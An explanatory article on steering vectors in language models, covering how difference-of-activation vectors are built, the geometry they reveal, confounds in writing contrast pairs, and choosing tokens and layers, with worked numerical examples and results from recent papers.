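# Steering vectors as differences between concept values, and the geometry they reveal in language models

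## What a steering vector is

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal state during text generation to change one property of the text, such as its language or the gender of the person it describes. The simplest way to get one is to run the model on text with one setting of the property, run it again on text with another setting, and subtract the first internal state from the second. Adding the result during a later run should push the output from the first setting towards the second.

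*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) compares steering with two older ways of adapting a trained model. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and prompting changes its input. Steering changes the intermediate results of the computation and leaves the weights and input as they were, so an operator can undo it immediately by no longer adding the vector. The method grew out of interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, and is still used for it. A vector that turns English output into French is presumably related to how the model arranges languages, and comparing it with the vector for gender might show how the two concepts lie relative to each other.

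### Tokens, activations and the softmax

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. LLaMA-2, a model family that Meta released in 2023 and that much of this research used, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. A model first looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each input token. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer computes a new vector from the token's current vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds the result to the current vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, usually citing *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). An activation is the vector the model holds for one token at one layer. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, an activation has 1,600 numbers, so a ten-token sentence produces ten lists of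 1,600 numbers at every layer.

Nearly everything that follows relies on two ways of comparing vectors. The dot product multiplies them entry by entry and sums the results, so (1, 2) · (3, 4) = 3 + 8 = 11. The cosine is the dot product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of its dot product with itself. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

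To produce the next token, the model takes its final activation h and computes the dot product with a stored vector u for every token in the vocabulary, the unembedding vector. The result is that token's score. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(y given the context) = exp(h · u(y)) / Σ exp(h · u(z)), with the sum running over all tokens z.

The sum in the denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare two tokens. The log odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore h · (u(queen) − u(king)). So even without steering, which of two words is more likely depends on the difference between their vectors.

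### Concepts, values and pairs

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) supplies the definitions that most later work uses. A concept is anything about a text that can vary while the rest stays the same, and its values are the forms it can take. For example, the concept of language has values such as English and French, and the concept of gender has the values male and female. A counterfactual pair is two words or texts that differ only in the value of one concept, such as "king" and "queen", or "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Reversing the order of the pair reverses the sign of the difference.

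Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and language are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of male or female and English or French. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not causally separable, because a word cannot undergo both changes at once.

Let h₀ be the activation at one value of a concept and h₁ the activation at the other, with everything else equal. The steering vector is v = h₁ − h₀.

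In an idealized model, each activation has three numbers, the first for royalty, the second for gender (0 for male, 1 for female) and the third for language (0 for English, 1 for French). Then king is (1, 0, 0), queen is (1, 1, 0), roi is (1, 0, 1) and reine is (1, 1, 1). Subtracting king from queen gives the gender vector (0, 1, 0), and so does subtracting roi from reine. The difference computed from the English pair can therefore be added to roi to get exactly reine. The language vector, roi minus king, is (0, 0, 1). Its dot product with the gender vector is 0, so the two concepts lie at right angles. Adding the gender vector to queen gives (1, 2, 0), which matches no word, because the vector moves every starting point by the same amount whether or not the result is meaningful.

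The effect on output is just as easy to follow. Take the four triples as unembedding vectors this time, and let some context produce the final activation (2, −1, −1). Adding the gender vector at strength 2 turns this into (2, 1, −1), and the softmax over the four words gives:

| Word | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 2 | 0.53 | 2 | 0.20 |
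| queen | 1 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.53 |
| roi | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.07 |
| reine | 0 | 0.07 | 2 | 0.20 |

The two female words together rise from 0.27 to 0.73, while the two French words together stay at 0.27. Steering has changed the concept it was aimed at without any off-target effects, meaning effects on other concepts.

In a real model, the coordinates have no labels, and gender is a direction across all 1,600 numbers, not the second entry of three. The difference also varies from pair to pair, so researchers average over many pairs and find by trial how strongly to add the result.

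### From word analogies to activation addition

The idea that differences of this kind carry meaning is older than the transformer, the architecture of today's language models. It began with word embeddings, in which each word has a single fixed vector. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues popularized the best-known example in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013). If you subtract the vector for "Man" from the vector for "King" and add the vector for "Woman", the closest word to the result is "Queen". They then designed new embedding models, known as word2vec, to preserve such regularities. In *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020), Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar explain the reasoning with capital cities. If Paris minus France points the same way as Beijing minus China, and the same holds for other capitals, then the common direction can count as the encoding of the relation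 "capital of".

The evidence from word analogies was weaker than the headline accuracy suggested. Analogy programs usually exclude the three words of the question from the possible answers. When Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, let them back in, the nearest word to the computed point was the starting word in 93% of cases. Given "debug", "debugging" and "scream", for example, the arithmetic would mostly return "scream". On plurals, a baseline that ignored the relation and returned the starting word's nearest neighbour scored 70%, presumably because "bananas" lies close to "banana" whatever the offset, and even moving in the opposite direction scored 45%. The standard method beat these baselines in every category, so the offsets held some information, but a good part of the accuracy came from closeness alone. Accuracy also depended on the test set.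 GloVe, another embedding model, reportedly reached 75% on the usual analogies but fell below 30% on a larger benchmark (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*).

None of this refutes the existence of a shared direction. Fournier and his co-authors distinguish faults in the analogy test from the question of whether the offsets point the same way, and the remedy is to measure the offsets directly.

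Fixed word vectors also cannot capture how context changes a word's meaning. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) illustrates this with the sentence "He called me an idiot, but he was just joking." Whether "idiot" is an insult there depends on the rest of the sentence, but its fixed vector is the same in every sentence. Concepts such as truthfulness or toxicity need context, which a transformer's activations contain because each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens.

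Moving the arithmetic inside a generating model took about a decade. Researchers on image generators had shown by 2016 that shifting the internal state along one direction could make a face smile. For text, Subramani and colleagues searched for "steering vectors" in 2022 by gradient descent, a gradual numerical optimisation that they had to repeat for every vector. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, dropped the search and subtracted. Their method, activation addition, goes as follows:

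1. Write two prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad them to the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each and record the activations entering one chosen layer.
3. Subtract the second set from the first and multiply by a strength c.
4. Run the model on the user's prompt, add the result to the activations at that layer, aligned with the start of the prompt, and let the run continue.

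With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." Turner and colleagues disclose that this was the most striking of three completions, so their counts are better evidence. They measured how often a second vector, for the topic of weddings, produced text containing a wedding-related word. Steering at the best layer raised the rate from roughly 2% to over 90%. When the task was to continue a negative film review positively, steering raised the success rate of the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 from 42% to 67%, but a standard measure of disfluency also rose, from about 6 to 15. When the task was to turn a positive review negative, success rose only from 14% to 27%.

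These are old models, and a single pair of prompts is little data for computing a vector. Successors such as contrastive activation addition average over many pairs. Researchers currently disagree about how reliable these methods are. Ostermann and colleagues rate difference-based steering as reliable on the published evidence, with mixed results on whether it carries over to new settings. Braun tested contrastive activation addition on 36 sets of questions about a chat model's behaviour and found that the vectors worked on average, but the size of the effect varied between samples, and steering was unreliable for many behaviours.

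### Three meanings of "linear representation"

Turner and colleagues took their success as evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a model represents high-level concepts as directions in its activation space. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They also complain, with some justice, that it has no settled meaning. In its strong version, the hypothesis is that all the features a model uses are directions, which a few counterexamples are enough to refute. The weak version is that only some features need to be directions, and almost nothing could refute it, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of those features.

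Part of the trouble is that "linear" covers three different findings, which Park and colleagues were careful to separate.

The subspace sense concerns pairs of words. Queen minus king should point in the same direction as woman minus man, and as every other difference between a female word and its male counterpart, though the lengths may vary. In the three-number model, the differences are identical.

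In the measurement sense, a concept is linearly readable if a probe predicts its value accurately on new text. A probe is a linear classifier that takes the dot product of an activation with a list of weights and uses the result to predict the concept's value. In the three-number model, the weights (0, 1, 0) give 0 for king and roi and 1 for queen and reine.

In the intervention sense, adding a vector should change the concept's value in the output and leave other concepts unchanged. Park and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2 with the context "Long live the", which the model is most likely to continue with "king". They added a male-to-female vector, built from word pairs, to the final activation at increasing strengths. At strength 0.1 the top word was "Queen", at 0.2 it was "queen", and at 0.4 "king" had dropped out of the top five, behind "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women". In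 a companion test, the same vector raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but did not change the odds of "King" over "king", so it did not affect capitalisation.

Park and colleagues also prove that the three senses are equivalent under certain conditions. Their theorems cover only the final activation, which is multiplied by the unembedding vectors, whereas Turner and colleagues, like most who steer, got their best results in earlier layers. Lee and colleagues warn against applying the theory to those layers. Outside the conditions of the proofs, the three findings can differ.

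A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the rest of the computation uses it. The result may also depend on how one divides the concept into values. Lee and colleagues cite a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the values were "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was.

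A probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of equal length. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes this point by describing the same activations in new coordinates. In the three-number model, for example, we can keep the first two numbers and replace the third with the sum of gender and language. King is still (1, 0, 0) and roi is still (1, 0, 1), but queen becomes (1, 1, 1) and reine becomes (1, 1, 2). We can adjust the rest of the model so that its outputs stay the same. The steering vector from king to queen is now (0, 1, 1), as is the one from roi to reine, while the probe that reads gender is still (0, 1, 0). The steering vector and the probe were identical in the old coordinates, but they are 45 degrees apart in the new ones.

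People commonly add the probe to an activation as if it were a steering vector. Adding it to roi gives (1, 0, 1) + (0, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 1), which is queen, so the gender changes as intended but the language changes too. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) raises the same objection to adding probes directly and proposes a correction designed to disturb other concepts as little as possible. Subtracting one activation from another avoids the confusion, because the difference is the right kind of thing to add to a third activation.

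There are therefore two questions to ask about a steering vector. The first is whether adding it changes the intended concept and little else. The second is what its direction reveals about how the model arranges its concepts. These questions need separate evidence. The vector that turned roi into queen would have passed a test that checked only gender, even though it also changed the language. And the angle between the gender and language vectors is 90 degrees in the first set of coordinates but 45 degrees in the second, although the model behaves the same in both.

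## Choosing the two values and writing the pairs

To build a vector for positive sentiment, a researcher can take activations on positive text and subtract activations on either negative text, the opposite value, or text that expresses no sentiment. *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) has examples of both, contrasting "I found the film wonderfully engaging" with the negative "I found the film painfully dull" and the neutral "I watched the film in the evening".

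### Opposite or absence

To see how the results differ, suppose an idealized model represents each text with two numbers, the first for whether it expresses an opinion (0 or 1) and the second for its sentiment (−1, 0 or 1). The positive sentence is (1, 1), the negative one (1, −1) and the neutral one (0, 0). Positive minus negative is (0, 2), which contains only sentiment because both sentences express an opinion and the first number cancels. Positive minus neutral is (1, 1), which mixes opinion and sentiment equally.

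Each vector gives the correct result for the change it was computed from, but not for the other change. Adding (1, 1) to the negative sentence gives (2, 0), which represents an opinion that is twice as strong but neither favourable nor unfavourable. Adding (0, 2) to the neutral sentence gives (0, 2), which represents high praise in a text that expresses no opinion.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared opposite and absence vectors in five open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, on sentiment, political leaning and expressions of depression. They moved activations the same distance along each vector and scored the result with a probe trained to distinguish the two opposite values. On average, the opposite vector raised the probe's score by 0.294 and the absence vector by 0.055, less than a fifth as much. In the two-number model, the absence vector would have had 71% of the opposite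 vector's effect, so the real absence vectors presumably pointed mostly at things other than the contrast between the two values. The test favours the opposite vector, because the probe was trained on that same contrast. It also measured edited activations, not generated text.

Another of their experiments seems to favour pairing a concept with its absence rather than its opposite. They wrote matched sentences on 24 topics per concept, computed the mean difference on some of the topics, and measured what share of the squared length of a left-out topic's difference lay along that mean. In the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, the share was 6.4% for left-wing minus right-wing statements (a cosine of about 0.25) and 65.1% for left-wing minus neutral ones (about 0.81). The share was also larger with neutral statements in the other four models.

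The left-minus-neutral differences may agree across topics because of how the sentences are worded. On health insurance, the left-wing speaker favours "expanding publicly funded health coverage", the right-wing speaker favours "relying more on privately purchased health coverage", and the neutral sentence reports that "different proposals are being discussed by the public". Subtracting the neutral sentence from the left-wing one therefore also captures the change from an impersonal report to a first-person preference. If the neutral sentences on other topics follow the same template, every difference includes that change, and the differences will agree for a reason unrelated to left-wing politics. Left minus right leaves only the policy content, which varies by topic.

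Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues did not separate these explanations, but their sentiment results point to the same conclusion. The share in Gemma-2-2B depended heavily on the wording of the neutral sentence. It was 75.6% when that sentence was of the type "I had no strong feelings about the film" and 37.3% when it was a plain description, slightly below the 40.8% for the negative sentence. Both neutral sentences provide a comparison with absence, so absence alone cannot account for the agreement.

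"Absence" can also mean several things. For the sentence "My usual hobbies have lost all their appeal", they wrote three counterparts: in the first, the hobbies interest the speaker about as much as before; in the second, they "have not lost their ordinary appeal"; and in the third, they bring excitement and delight. The shares for these three were 30.4%, 68.0% and 22.0%. Subtracting "not depressed" can therefore give three different vectors, depending on which counterpart is used.

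Subtracting the opposite value generally works better when the aim is to move text from one value to the other. But many concepts, such as weddings or biomedicine, have no opposite. The researcher then has to pick a collection of other texts for comparison, and the vector will also contain any other differences between the two collections.

The choice between opposite values and presence versus absence also matters for conceptors. A conceptor is a matrix that retains many directions, each with its own strength, whereas a mean difference retains one. Used as an amplifier, it strengthens an activation's existing components along those directions, so it can make positive text more positive and negative text more negative. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found that conceptors fitted to opposite values did both in all 30 test conditions, while those fitted to presence and absence did both in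 only 7. They also used conceptors as filters during generation to try to express the input's own value more strongly. A language-model judge preferred the filtered output to the unsteered output in 47.1% of cases, with ties counted as failures, compared with 13.4% for adding a mean difference and 74.4% for asking for stronger expression in the prompt.

### Four ways to build a pair

Single words are the easiest pairs to write, and pairs such as "king" and "queen" have no surrounding text that could differ. The two words can still differ in ways unrelated to the concept. A queen is also a chess piece and a kind of bee, and one word of a pair may be much more common than the other. Averaging over many word pairs dilutes these differences. A larger limitation is that concepts such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, have no word pairs at all.

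Minimally edited sentence pairs add context and try to keep it the same in both sentences. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues wrote 100 such pairs per concept, and the best of them change one word, as in "Nothing interests me" and "Everything interests me". Keeping everything else the same is hard. Their pair "I support student debt relief" and "I oppose student debt cancellation" changes the noun along with the stance. In another of their collections, "I have no appetite and food feels like a chore" has ten words, while its counterpart, "I enjoy my meals and eat well", has seven. One such mismatch does no harm, but if the depressed sentence is longer in most pairs, the vector will partly represent sentence length.

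*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky et al., 2023) introduced a method in which both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and the same two answers. One prompt ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the other ends with the letter of the answer that does not. The researchers take the difference between the activations at the two letters and average it over many questions. Of the four designs, this one gives the most closely matched pairs for a complex behaviour, because the question, the wording of the answers and the length are identical.

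The letter itself still differs. If the behaviour stands under A in a share p of the questions, the average contains

p(A − B) + (1 − p)(B − A) = (2p − 1)(A − B),

where A and B are the activations that belong to the letters as such. At p = 0.5 this is zero. At p = 0.7 the vector retains 0.4 of the difference between the two letters, so the behaviour should stand under each letter equally often. A further drawback is that the model never actually behaves in the relevant way. It only reads a letter that stands for doing so. Rimsky and her colleagues found that their vectors also changed open-ended answers from Llama 2 Chat, but Braun's later tests of the method, described above, found it unreliable for many behaviours.

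Opposed system prompts let the model show the behaviour itself. A system prompt is a standing instruction given to the model before the user's message. In Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues gave a language model the name and description of a trait, such as "evil", and had it write a set of questions and five pairs of system prompts. In each pair, one prompt demanded the trait and the other forbade it. The model under study answered the same questions under both prompts. A second model graded the answers, and the researchers discarded those that did not follow their prompt. The vector is the difference between the average activations over the two sets of answers.

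Here the activations come from text that the model wrote while displaying the trait, which is presumably closer to what steering should produce. But only the question is held constant, so an evil answer and a considerate one may also differ in length, layout, vocabulary and whether the model refuses. A model told not to be evil may also be either ordinary or conspicuously kind, so it is unclear whether the pair contrasts evil with its absence or with its opposite.

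No design is best throughout. Tighter pairs admit fewer accidental differences but contain less of the behaviour, and looser ones do the reverse.

### What an impure difference contains

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, offer a simple way to reason about accidental differences. They write the difference between two activations as a weighted sum:

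v = α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + … + αₙaₙ

Each a is a unit vector that stands for a concept, and each α is how much that concept changed between the two texts.

Suppose the steering vector computed from a set of pairs has a component of 1.0 along the target concept, 0.6 along text length, because the positive texts tend to be longer, and 0.3 along formality, with the three directions at right angles. Whenever steering with this vector moves the target by one unit, it also moves text length by 0.6 and formality by 0.3. These side effects occur even though the vector seems fairly close to the target direction for a space with thousands of dimensions. Its magnitude is √(1.0² + 0.6² + 0.3²) = √1.45 ≈ 1.20, so its cosine with the target direction is 1.0/1.20 ≈ 0.83, an angle of 34 degrees. Adding more pairs of the same kind will not help, because averaging removes only differences that cancel out across pairs.

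Impurity also distorts the geometry. If a second concept is at right angles to the first and its pairs have the same flaw, with weights of 1.0 on the target and 0.6 on length, the dot product of the two vectors is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Their cosine is 0.36/(1.20 × 1.17) ≈ 0.26. A researcher who compared the vectors would conclude that the concepts are mildly related, although the overlap comes entirely from the longer sentences on the positive side of both sets of pairs.

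The example assumes perpendicular directions for simplicity. Gao and colleagues drop that assumption because a space of d dimensions has room for at most d perpendicular directions, and a model may well represent more concepts than that. When directions overlap, the cosine no longer measures purity. If the length direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the target, the same three weights give a cosine of 0.91 with the target, although the pairs are no cleaner.

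The cylinder in the name is defined for a single text. Its axis runs from the activation on the original text to the activation on a version that expresses the concept. A steering vector averaged over many texts will deviate from that axis. According to Gao and colleagues, the direction of the deviation determines whether the concept appears at low strength or only at high strength. They also say that nobody can calculate the favourable direction from the axis, because many different sets of weights add up to the same vector. They tested this with 100 concepts, mainly on two older models, Gemma-2B and LLaMA-2-7B. When they shrank the part of the steering vector that deviated from the axis, the concept needed more strength to appear, but the text also stayed coherent for longer. Texts with similar axes did not need similar strengths (correlation −0.034).

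These results are consistent with the hypothesis, but they do not test its central formula. Once there are enough concept directions to span the space, any vector equals some weighted sum of them, so the formula cannot fail. The correlation would also be missing if the strength at which a concept emerges were a noisy measurement. The formula would become informative with evidence that its terms can be separated and that they correspond to distinct changes in the output.

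### Splitting a mean difference into parts

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*. They were responding to side effects such as one reported in 2024, where steering a model towards awareness of gender bias increased its age bias. They used two pairs of text collections. The first compared a concept with its absence, by subtracting answers to general instructions from answers to biomedical questions. The second compared opposites, using unsafe minus safe answers. They used two layers each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

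Their procedure went as follows:

1. Record the activation at every token of the answers in both collections.
2. Match each positive activation with the most similar negative one in the same batch and subtract, which gives a large set of individual differences.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small network that learns a list of directions, here 16, and rebuilds each input as a sum of a few of them, here about four.
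4. Steer the model with each direction, have a language model describe what changed, and keep the directions that are relevant, distinct and true to their descriptions.

To score a vector, they steered the model on 128 general instructions and had a judge name the most prominent concept that steering had added to each answer. The score is the average cosine similarity between the text embeddings of the 128 names, so a vector that always adds the same concept scores high. The table gives the score for the plain mean difference and the average score for the directions that survived the filter. It also includes two controls. The first replaces the autoencoder with singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the main directions in a set of vectors. The second puts 16 randomly chosen differences through the same filter.

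| Texts, model and layer | Mean difference | Autoencoder | Singular value decomposition | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical, Qwen, 13 | 0.185 | 0.331 | 0.396 | 0.209 |
| Biomedical, Qwen, 20 | 0.205 | 0.329 | 0.452 | 0.187 |
| Biomedical, Llama, 15 | 0.176 | 0.455 | 0.554 | 0.249 |
| Biomedical, Llama, 23 | 0.143 | 0.406 | 0.325 | 0.389 |
| Unsafe, Qwen, 13 | 0.504 | 0.438 | 0.384 | 0.549 |
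| Unsafe, Qwen, 20 | 0.241 | 0.423 | 0.446 | 0.230 |
| Unsafe, Llama, 15 | 0.193 | 0.551 | 0.373 | 0.276 |
| Unsafe, Llama, 23 | 0.155 | 0.291 | 0.385 | none survived |

The autoencoder's directions outperformed the mean difference in seven of eight settings. In the exception, the mean difference itself captured only one topic, cyberattacks. For biomedicine, the separate directions covered topics such as cell signalling, medical treatment, disease and discussion of research findings. The mean difference was also close to a sum of the learned directions. When Hiramatsu and colleagues passed it through the autoencoder, the output had an average cosine of 0.96 with the original and used 9 to 14 of the 16 directions. In the earlier layers, removing one unwanted component from the unsafe vector also changed the model's behaviour as they had predicted.

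A mean difference can be a mixture, and narrower vectors can be extracted from it. The evidence that these vectors are *the* parts of the mixture is much weaker. Singular value decomposition scored higher in five of the eight settings and found partly different concepts. In one setting, enlarging the list from 16 directions to 128 raised the number that passed the filter from 7 to 33, so the number of parts depends on the size of the list. Random differences that passed the filter beat the mean difference in five of the seven settings where any passed, so some of the improvement comes from the filter, although the autoencoder supplied 36 usable directions in total and random choice only 13. Hiramatsu and colleagues acknowledge most of this and do not claim that their decomposition is unique. They also relied on language models for every judgement, with no human labels to check them against.

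Another problem is that the score penalizes breadth as well as impurity. "Disease" and "cell signalling" are different names, but both belong to biomedicine, and a pure biomedical vector might well produce one on some prompts and the other on the rest. A low score is better evidence of contamination when some of the names are unrelated to the concept, such as "heavy traffic fuel consumption increase", which the biomedical mean difference also produced.

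### When the correct answer is also the likely one

Some confounds arise however the researcher words the pairs. A correct answer and a wrong one usually also differ in how likely the model was to give them, so subtracting the activation on the wrong answer from the activation on the correct one captures both differences. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, argue that the difference in likelihood dominates. They define an answer's basin as all the continuations that lead to that answer, so a bare "42" and a page of working that ends in 42 belong to the same basin. The basin's mass is the total probability of those continuations.

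Suppose that in the weighted sum, correctness has a weight of 0.2 and the model's own preference has a weight of 1.0, with the two directions at right angles. Subtracting wrong from correct then gives (0.2, 1.0) on questions where the model favours the correct answer and (0.2, −1.0) on questions where it favours the wrong one. The cosine between these two vectors is −0.96/1.04 ≈ −0.92, so the vector almost reverses although no label has changed.

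Yu and colleagues looked for this reversal in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, using science questions, a test of social bias and a test of safety knowledge. They sorted the questions by whether the model favoured the correct answer, took 80 pairs from each group and averaged the correct-minus-wrong differences within each group. The two averages pointed in opposing directions on all three datasets. But they compared the averages in a two-dimensional projection fitted to those same differences, which could exaggerate the opposition. Measuring the cosine between the averages in the full space would be more convincing.

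They also held the vector fixed and varied the questions. For Gemma-3-4B, they built a correct-minus-wrong vector from questions where the model already favoured the correct answer, using 100 questions for social bias and 300 for safety. When they added the vector on new questions, whichever answer the model already favoured gained more probability than the other, even when the favoured answer was wrong.

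Qwen2.5-7B usually favours correct answers, so a direction for "favoured" can easily be mistaken for a direction for "correct". The cleanest evidence comes from probes that Yu and colleagues trained only on pairs of wrong answers, with the more likely answer as the positive example, so nothing in the training separated right from wrong. On four-choice science questions, one such probe still picked the correct answer 78% of the time, while choosing the answer text with the highest average log probability per token was right 50% of the time.

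The paper's subtitle, "We are not probing or steering concepts", is a broader claim than this. The steering reversal comes from one model and two datasets, and the vector was built only from questions where preference and correctness coincided, so it was bound to contain preference at full strength. Yu and colleagues do not report a test with a vector built from equal numbers of questions where the two coincided and where they conflicted, with preference gaps of similar size so that preference cancels. If that vector still promoted correct answers, there would be a correctness direction. The effect was also milder on school mathematics, with solutions that Qwen2.5-3B wrote out in full. A probe trained on questions where the model favoured a wrong answer still chose a correct solution 70.7% of the time, against 78.7% for one trained on questions where it favoured a correct answer, although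 many of the 128 solutions sampled per question may have been correct.

The argument is also limited to concepts that describe behaviour in question answering, so it gives no particular reason to doubt a gender vector from "king" and "queen". It applies directly to contrastive activation addition, because the model would have chosen one of the two letters in each pair anyway.

### Checks for a confounded pair set

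A pair set is confounded when some other property changes along with the target in most of its pairs. Several checks are cheap enough to run before steering anything:

1. Count what can be counted on each side, such as tokens, negations, first-person pronouns and punctuation marks. Then train a classifier on the counts alone to guess which side a text comes from. Accuracy well above 50% on held-out pairs identifies what to rewrite.

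2. Swap every arbitrary marker. If the pairs use answer letters, print each question in both orders and average the two differences, as Yu and colleagues did when they measured vectors from answer letters.

3. Ask which text of each pair the unsteered model finds more likely, split the pairs accordingly and compute a vector from each group. If the two vectors are similar, preference contributes little. If they are opposed, it contributes most of what is there.

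4. Keep the positive texts and change what you subtract, from the opposite to a plain description to an undecided speaker. Any component that appears with only one of these probably comes from the wording of that comparison text.

5. Build a placebo vector from pairs that differ in the suspected confound but not in the target, for instance long neutral texts minus short neutral texts. In the worked example, this would give the length direction, which has a cosine of 0.6/1.20 = 0.50 with the steering vector. Subtracting the component along it would raise the cosine with the target from 0.83 to 0.96. The subtraction is safe only if length and target really are at right angles, since otherwise it removes part of the target as well. Rewriting the pairs to equal length avoids that risk.

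## Computing the vector from the activations

With the pairs written, computing the vector takes four steps:

1. Run the model on both texts of every pair.
2. Choose a layer and a token position, and record the activation there for each text.
3. Average the activations over the texts with one concept value, and separately over the texts with the other.
4. Subtract the second average from the first.

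If a⁺ᵢ and a⁻ᵢ are the two activations from pair i, and there are n pairs, the steering vector is

v = (1/n) Σ (a⁺ᵢ − a⁻ᵢ) = (1/n) Σ a⁺ᵢ − (1/n) Σ a⁻ᵢ.

The two sides are equal because the order of adding and subtracting doesn't matter. Here is an example with three pairs and two numbers per activation:

| Pair | Positive text | Negative text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
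| 2 | (5, 2) | (3, 2) | (2, 0) |
| 3 | (4, 3) | (4, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Average | (4, 2) | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |

If we shuffle the negative texts so that each positive text has the wrong partner, the differences become (−1, 0), (3, 2) and (1, 1), and their average is still (1, 1). The choice of partners therefore doesn't affect the vector, but pairing ensures that the positive and negative averages cover the same topics. If the third negative text is missing, the negative average becomes (2.5, 1) and the vector becomes (1.5, 1), although the concept hasn't changed. Researchers commonly use a few hundred texts, and the number they need depends on how much the differences vary.

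The length of the mean difference is the distance between the two averages, so adding the vector once moves the average negative activation exactly onto the average positive one. Comparisons between methods often discard this length. For example, *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives every vector length 1 and chooses its sign so that a larger dot product with an activation is associated with the concept being present.

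### Which token to read

The texts "I found the film wonderfully engaging" and "I found the film painfully dull" have identical activations at "film", because activations depend only on the current token and earlier ones, so the difference there is zero. The difference between the activations at "wonderfully" and "painfully" is large, but in early layers much of it presumably reflects only that the words are different. It is better to use a later token that is the same in both texts. In their paper on *Dialz*, a software toolkit for steering, Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2025) describe the final token as the typical choice.

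Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) show how much this matters in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*. They computed vectors in Llama-3.1-8B (2024) for 512 concepts, which were fears, places a person might love, personas, fields of expertise and moods. For each concept, they asked the model for its thoughts on 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it". Half of the prompts began with an instruction that activated the concept, for instance to personify someone afraid of marriage.

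Every prompt ended with the same four tokens: a marker that opens the reply's header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. The table shows how well the mean difference worked when taken at each token. The last column is for a method that chooses among the four tokens separately at each layer.

| Concepts | Header opens | "assistant" | Header closes | Line break | Chosen per layer |
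|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 72.5% | 6.1% | 5.9% | 6.7% | 75.6% |
| Places | 72.3% | 8.3% | 15.4% | 24.2% | 77.3% |
| Personas | 39.0% | 12.4% | 48.9% | 27.4% | 60.2% |
| Experts | 9.2% | 14.1% | 43.1% | 43.7% | 61.0% |
| Moods | 53.9% | 80.8% | 97.1% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Average | 49.4% | 24.3% | 42.1% | 40.0% | 74.4% |

Reading the activations two tokens later reduced success on fears from 72.5% to 5.9% and raised it on moods from 53.9% to 97.1%. A researcher who tried only one position could easily conclude that the model has no usable direction for one of the two concepts.

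A vector from a poor position may still capture part of a concept. Davarmanesh and her colleagues steered a model towards a fear of bacteria and asked for the scariest thing in the world. With a vector read at the closing marker, the answer was "Being trapped in a never-ending nightmare". With a vector from the per-layer method, it was tapeworms in contaminated water. The first vector apparently captured fear but not bacteria, so it would have passed a test that only checked whether the output sounded frightened.

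The per-layer method uses attention, the weights that determine how much a layer draws on each earlier token when it updates a given one. At each layer, it selects the token that put the most total weight on the instruction in any single prompt. This rule is fragile, since success on places fell from 77.3% to 42.9% when Davarmanesh and colleagues used the average over prompts instead of the maximum. The method also requires a separate instruction that introduces the concept, which minimally edited sentence pairs don't have.

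Different positions can also give quite different vectors that work about equally well. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed vectors from seven types of prompt for each of 36 behaviours. Some types ended with the answer, and the researchers read the activation there. Others stopped before the answer and used instructions or worked examples to encourage or discourage the behaviour. Pairs of vectors from the same questions had cosines between 0.07 (almost perpendicular) and 0.86. No type was clearly the best at steering. A vector that steers well is therefore not necessarily the only direction for the behaviour.

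### Which layer to read

The usual way to choose a layer is to compute a vector at each one, steer with each vector on some trial prompts, and keep the layer that works best. The final test needs different prompts, because the best of many layers will look good partly by luck. In very early layers, the activation still mostly reflects single words, so the vector may not capture the concept. In very late layers, little computation remains, so the vector probably does little more than raise the scores of particular words.

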